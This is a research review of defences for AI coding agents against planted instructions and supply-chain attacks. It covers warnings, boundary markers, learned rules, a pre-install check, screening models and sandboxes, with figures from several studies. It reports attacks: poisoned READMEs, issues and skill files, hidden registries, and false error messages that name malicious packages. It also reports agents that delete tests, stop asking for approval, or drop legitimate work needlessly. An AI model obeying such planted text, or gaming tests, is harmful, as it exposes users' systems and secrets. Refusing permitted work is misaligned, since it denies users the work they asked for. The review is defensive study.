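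Without a security prompt, Sonnet 4.6 installed a malicious package from the local registry in all 10 runs. When the user then asked for a quick security review, the model found the problem all 10 times, but the package's code had already run.

### Warnings written for a particular attack

In the skill-file tests by Schmotz and colleagues, the forbidding policies served as warnings. The researchers put them in the system prompt or, for Codex, in a rules file. They wrote each one for a particular planted instruction, so the warnings were better targeted than a real team could manage.

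Averaged over 11 models, the agents carried out 42.5% of the planted instructions with no policy and 30.3% with the warning. (These averages use the paper's full results table.) Completion of the users' tasks didn't fall on average; it was 84.3% with no policy and 86.4% with the warning.

The warning's benefit depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 30.2% to 6.5% and Opus 4.5's from 26.6% to 7.2%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell only from 46.0% to 42.4%. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 also completed fewer tasks with the warning. Opus 4.5's completion rate fell from 96.1% to 85.7%, or about eight fewer tasks out of 77.

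A warning about the very action at issue fails surprisingly often, perhaps partly because of its wording. One published example forbids sending files to "unapproved destinations" but doesn't list the approved ones. The skill describes the attacker's server as "our central server", so an agent could read both texts and conclude that the transfer is allowed.

An attacker who also controls the skill's short description can undo most of the warning's benefit. For three of the models, the average attack success rate was 46.8% with no policy and 26.1% with the warning. Adding one sentence to the description raised it to 43.7%. The description is also loaded into the system prompt, so the model reads the attacker's sentence in the same place as the warning.

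### General rules and boundary markers

The security rules in *Beyond the Payload* were broader, including a ban on running unverified code and a requirement to confirm before making network requests. Agents with these rules warned the user more often than agents without them, but the two groups' confidence intervals for leaked secrets overlapped. According to the paper, the warning often came too late to stop the planted code.

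The rules may also have fit the tasks poorly. When an agent runs a project's tests, the planted code makes the network request rather than the agent, so a rule about confirming network requests might never seem to apply.

The harness can put boundary markers before and after outside material and tell the model not to follow any instructions between them. Singh and colleagues tried this with the malicious issues in IssueTrojanBench, and it offered little protection.

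Markers are hard to use with an issue because the text between them is the task, and an agent that obeyed none of it would have nothing to do. They may also work poorly because models judge a text's role more by its style than by its tags, as Ye and colleagues found. Some of the stricter filters that Mavali and colleagues tested had the opposite problem and removed instructions that the agent needed.

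### Security text generated from past attacks

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLSHIELD*, had a language model write the security text from examples of attacks. The full text, up to 10,000 characters long, went into the system prompt before the session began. They used half of the cases in RedCode, a public collection of harmful requests for coding agents, to write the text and the other half to test it.

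Across six models in mini-SWE-agent, one general defensive text reduced the share of successful harmful runs from 67.4% to 43.6%. When the text covered only one kind of attack, the rate for that kind averaged 14.5%, but a team can use such a text only if it knows which attack to expect.

The general text had to cover 27 kinds of attack in the same space, which left little detail for each. Condensing the material also made it less effective. For groups of related attacks, the attack success rate was 36.2% with a text that the model had condensed, compared with 26.5% when the separate rules were joined and cut off at the same length.

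These results suggest that a warning can sometimes help against attacks it doesn't mention. With DeepSeek V3.2, the general text reduced the attack success rate from 79.0% to 43.9% even on kinds of attack that the researchers had left out when writing it. The requests in RedCode are openly harmful, so a general instruction to refuse harmful requests applies to all of them. An agent given the same instruction would probably still accept a vulnerable version number, because the number doesn't look harmful.

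Wu and colleagues make no claim about planted text, because RedCode doesn't separate what the user asks for from what the agent finds. Some of the reduction may also come from agents that got less done. With one version of the general text, gpt-oss-120B refused only 0.1% of the requests, but it tried and failed in 92.5% of runs, and its success rate fell to 7.4%.

The study can't show whether that agent would also have failed at honest work, because its test on harmless tasks only counted how often agents refused 731 ordinary task descriptions and didn't ask them to complete the tasks. With texts based on known attacks, agents refused at most 0.14% of the tasks on average. In one case, with a text based on recorded failures, Qwen3-Coder-Next refused 16.3%.

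### Rules learned from an agent's mistakes

In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) measured completed work. They turned 461 recorded failures of coding agents into 15 rules. Each rule has a condition, a forbidden action, any exceptions, a safe alternative and the stage of work where it applies. Under one rule, when a test exposes a bug, the agent should fix the code and not change the test unless the task asks for that change.

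The agent identifies the type of work, then loads only the rules for that type. This saves space, but Wu and colleagues avoided selective loading because a malicious request could lead the model to skip the security text.

Dai and Wang ran each of 100 tasks in Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 three times with the rules and three times without, for a total of 600 runs. Every task had several legitimate steps and one bad step, such as an unsafe request, a reference to a missing file or an ambiguous instruction.

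| Outcome | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Took at least one abnormal action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Handled the bad step correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| Completed all the legitimate work that was still possible | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Refused or abandoned legitimate work without need | 0% | 19.3% |
| Got everything right | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The fall in legitimate work could be chance, since its 95% interval runs from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 3. But when three reviewers examined the 300 runs with the rules, they found 55 in which the rules had cost some legitimate work, compared with 129 in which they had prevented an abnormal action. (In 29 runs they did both.)

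These figures measure abnormal actions, which include editing unrelated files and claiming unverified results. They are not attack success rates, partly because the bad step was part of the user's own instructions. All the tests used one project, the Python library Click, and the reviewers could tell which runs had the rules. The tested tasks came from the same collection as the failures the rules were based on, so the rules would probably work less well on unfamiliar problems.

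### Eight light defences compared

*RepoGuardBench* has 94 repair tasks with instructions planted in READMEs, issues, code comments, test logs or rules files. Its main experiment tested eight lightweight defences on four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of small open-weight models. Some of the defences change the context, and others restrict the agent's actions.

Larger models attempted the planted action more often, from 0% of the time with 1.5 billion parameters to 83% with 14 billion. The smallest model's 0% may reflect inability more than caution. None of the five main defences was clearly best at preserving the agent's ability to make repairs. The 2,340 runs were spread over four models and eight defences, so each pairing had only about 73 on average, too few to detect small differences.

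The next table covers every trial of added text so far. Each change runs from no defence to the defence.

| Trial and design | Models | Change in attack success | Change in task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagmar and Saraf: prompts about sources | Three GPT models in Codex | Hidden source missed: 100% to 7%. Vulnerable version missed: 100% throughout | No figure |
| Bagmar and Saraf: prompt about versions | Sonnet 4.6 | Vulnerable version missed: 80% to 0% | No figure |
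| Schmotz and colleagues: a warning for each planted instruction | 11 models in three harnesses | 42.5% to 30.3% | 84.3% to 86.4% |
| *Beyond the Payload*: general security rules | GPT-5.4 in Codex | No clear change, but more warnings | Figures in the paper conflict |
| Singh and colleagues: boundary markers | Commercial agents of early 2026 | Little protection | No figure |
| Wu and colleagues: generated security text | Six models in mini-SWE-agent | 67.4% to 43.6% | Counted refusals only |
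| Dai and Wang: 15 learned rules | Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | Abnormal runs: 69.0% to 26.7% | Fully correct runs: 21.7% to 35.0% |
| *RepoGuardBench*: eight light defences | Four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder | No single figure | No clear winner among five |

The figures in the attack column use different definitions of success, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Only Schmotz and colleagues, and Dai and Wang, give clear figures for completed work before and after adding a defence. Dai and Wang count a run as fully correct only if the agent also handles the bad step safely.

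### A check before anything installs

Bagmar and Saraf also built an outside check, a program of about 400 lines that plugs into Claude Code. It works in six steps:

1. Claude Code passes each command to the program before the shell runs it. The program ignores everything except Python install commands.
2. The program reads the package names, versions and download addresses in the command. It also opens any package list that the command refers to, which brings a hidden source into view.
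3. It compares each address with a short list of trusted ones. It flags any other address, and any attempt in the command to switch the package manager's configuration file.
4. It compares each name with those of popular packages and flags near matches, such as two swapped letters or a missing hyphen. It also flags names that don't exist on PyPI and packages first published less than 30 days ago.
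5. It looks up each version in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities, and flags a vulnerable version if a fixed one is available.
6. If it has flagged anything, it blocks the command and gives the agent the reasons. Otherwise the installation goes ahead.

The check caught 10 of the 11 scenarios tested, including the vulnerable versions that every agent had installed. It missed the package suggested in an error message. That package exists on PyPI, and the install command doesn't show where the agent got the name.

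Bagmar and Saraf argue that the check and the models each catch what the other misses, since every agent in their tests caught the error message. But in Fu and colleagues' tests, agents in commercial harnesses nearly always installed a package named in a false error reply. If such a package also passed the name, age and version checks, it could get past both the check and the model.

To measure false alarms, Bagmar and Saraf ran the name and source checks on the 1,000 most-downloaded PyPI packages. The checks flagged five (0.5%), all genuine packages whose names are one letter away from another package's, such as tomli and toml. If such errors occurred at random, a project with 50 of these packages would have about a 22% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.995⁵⁰).

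The real rate could be higher. The test used popular PyPI packages, which come from a trusted source, so the source check had nothing to flag, and the test left out the version check. The program would also block a company's genuine private registry until someone added it to the trusted list. Legitimate projects use a second registry often enough for this to be a regular nuisance.

The figure of 10 out of 11 is also a favourable estimate, since Bagmar and Saraf designed the program with these scenarios in mind. The program handles only Python and doesn't cover install commands that take all their packages from the project's own configuration. According to the published outline, it ignores a command that runs a Makefile, yet the results count the Makefile scenario as caught. Bagmar and Saraf don't say which command the program intercepted in that scenario. They also don't report what agents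 did after a block, when an agent might try another way of installing the package to finish the setup.

### Models that screen text and actions

Fixed rules can't judge every instruction, so some checks outside the agent use a second model. SpecGuard combines models with a proof checker. Before an agent used a skill, Schmotz and colleagues asked seven models whether they would recommend it. The models approved 88% to 99% of the clean skills and 4% to 35% of those with planted instructions.

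Opus 4.5 approved 4.4% of the altered skills when screening them, but carried out 26.6% of the planted instructions as a working agent. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is consistent with the prompt results, where models found more when asked to look. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 rejected every altered skill even when a policy expressly allowed the planted action. Opus 4.5 had also distrusted such policies as a working agent.

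Wu and colleagues tested two input filters on the same harmful requests they had used to test their security text. With Llama Guard 3, a separate model that reads each request, 42.7% of the requests succeeded, about the same as with the general text. With Prompt Guard 2, 67.6% succeeded, no better than with no defence. But when the researchers wrapped the requests in a role-playing template, Prompt Guard 2 recognised the template and refused almost all of them, which reduced the success rate to 0.2%.

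They also tested Task Shield and AGrail, which generates safety checks for each action, but neither did as well as Llama Guard 3. RedCode is a poor test of Task Shield's relevance check, though, because the harmful request is itself the user's task. None of the filters or action checks refused any of the 731 harmless descriptions.

### Approval prompts

An approval prompt lets a person catch what the model missed, but the command alone may not show that a source was altered or what a script contains. Someone who has approved dozens of harmless commands may also stop reading new ones.

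Attackers can also target the prompts themselves, as in the IssueTrojanBench issues that got agents to stop asking for approval.

None of these trials had a person respond to approval prompts, and *Beyond the Payload* leaves approval modes to future work. The closest evidence is Kao and colleagues' README study, in which reviewers missed every planted line. Those reviewers were reading for clarity, though, and a developer deciding whether to run a command may be more careful.

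### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits which files the agent's commands can change and which network addresses they can reach. It still works after an attack has fooled the model. In *RepoGuardBench*, agents in a strict sandbox completed the planted action only 2.1% of the time.

In most of those failures, the agent deleted tests after a rules file had called for it. The sandbox's checks depended on file locations, so they couldn't distinguish a harmful deletion from the edits to test files that a repair agent often has good reason to make. A sandbox also offers little protection against an insecure patch, because the agent writes the patch in a file it is supposed to change and the harm comes later.

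Network limits can stop theft, as OpenDevin's sandbox did in Kao and colleagues' experiments, but many tasks need network access. Bagmar and Saraf gave Codex full access for the Makefile test, so its poor results there don't show whether its sandbox would have blocked the download.

A sandbox that allowed connections only to PyPI should block an untrusted registry even if the model tried to connect to it. It would still let through a misspelt or vulnerable package from PyPI. Bagmar and Saraf didn't test such a sandbox.

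### Tracking where data came from

Some designs track where each piece of data came from and limit what it can influence. In one version, the system plans its steps from the user's request alone. Outside text can supply values for those steps, such as a date or an address, but can't add steps. *Beyond the Payload* recommends two designs that restrict the agent's steps, CaMeL and FIDES, as starting points for protecting coding agents, but doesn't test them. None of the other trials described here tested such a design on a coding agent.

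Coding tasks are difficult for this approach, because the system must read an unfamiliar project's README before it can plan how to install the project, and an altered line in the README could influence the plan. Schmotz and colleagues raise the same objection for skill files.

As a compromise, the README could specify the packages while a separate rule restricted their sources. That rule would serve much the same purpose as the source check in Bagmar and Saraf's program, and the attacker could still choose a vulnerable version of a package.

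### Adaptive attackers and harmless tasks

A defence that stops a fixed set of attacks may fail once the attacker knows about it, and it may also block legitimate work. Few of these trials properly tested for either problem.

| Trial | Could the attacker adapt to the defence? | Tests without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bagmar and Saraf: security prompts | No | None reported with the prompts |
| Bagmar and Saraf: pre-install check | No | 1,000 popular packages, names and sources only |
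| Schmotz and colleagues: warnings | Only by adding a preset sentence to the description | None with the warnings |
| Schmotz and colleagues: screening | No | Clean skills |
| *Beyond the Payload*: security rules | No | None, since every project contained planted code |
| Singh and colleagues: boundary markers | No, the issues were fixed | None in the main test |
| Wu and colleagues: generated text | Only through two fixed disguises | 731 descriptions, refusals only |
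| Dai and Wang: learned rules | No | None, since every task had a bad step |
| *RepoGuardBench*: light defences | No, the attack goals were fixed | Measured repairs as well as unsafe actions |

No trial gave the attacker access to the defence and let them revise the attack until it worked. Fu and colleagues' rewording test overcame much of the resistance of commercial agents, which suggests that such revisions could change the results a great deal.

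Added text seems especially exposed to this, because the attacker's words reach the same model. An attacker can write in a README that the company has approved an unfamiliar registry, or can write in an issue that the task requires a change to the tests, which would meet the exception in Dai and Wang's rule. Such claims can't change what a fixed program does, though an attacker can look for an install method that the program ignores.

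Testing defences on harmless tasks matters because most projects contain no attack. As an invented example, suppose one project in 1,000 is corrupted, and a defence catches 90% of corrupted projects but wrongly stops 0.5% of clean ones. Among 10,000 projects, it would catch nine of the ten corrupted ones and stop about 50 clean ones. Only about 15% of its alerts would be real, and a developer who had seen mostly false alerts might dismiss the next one without reading it.
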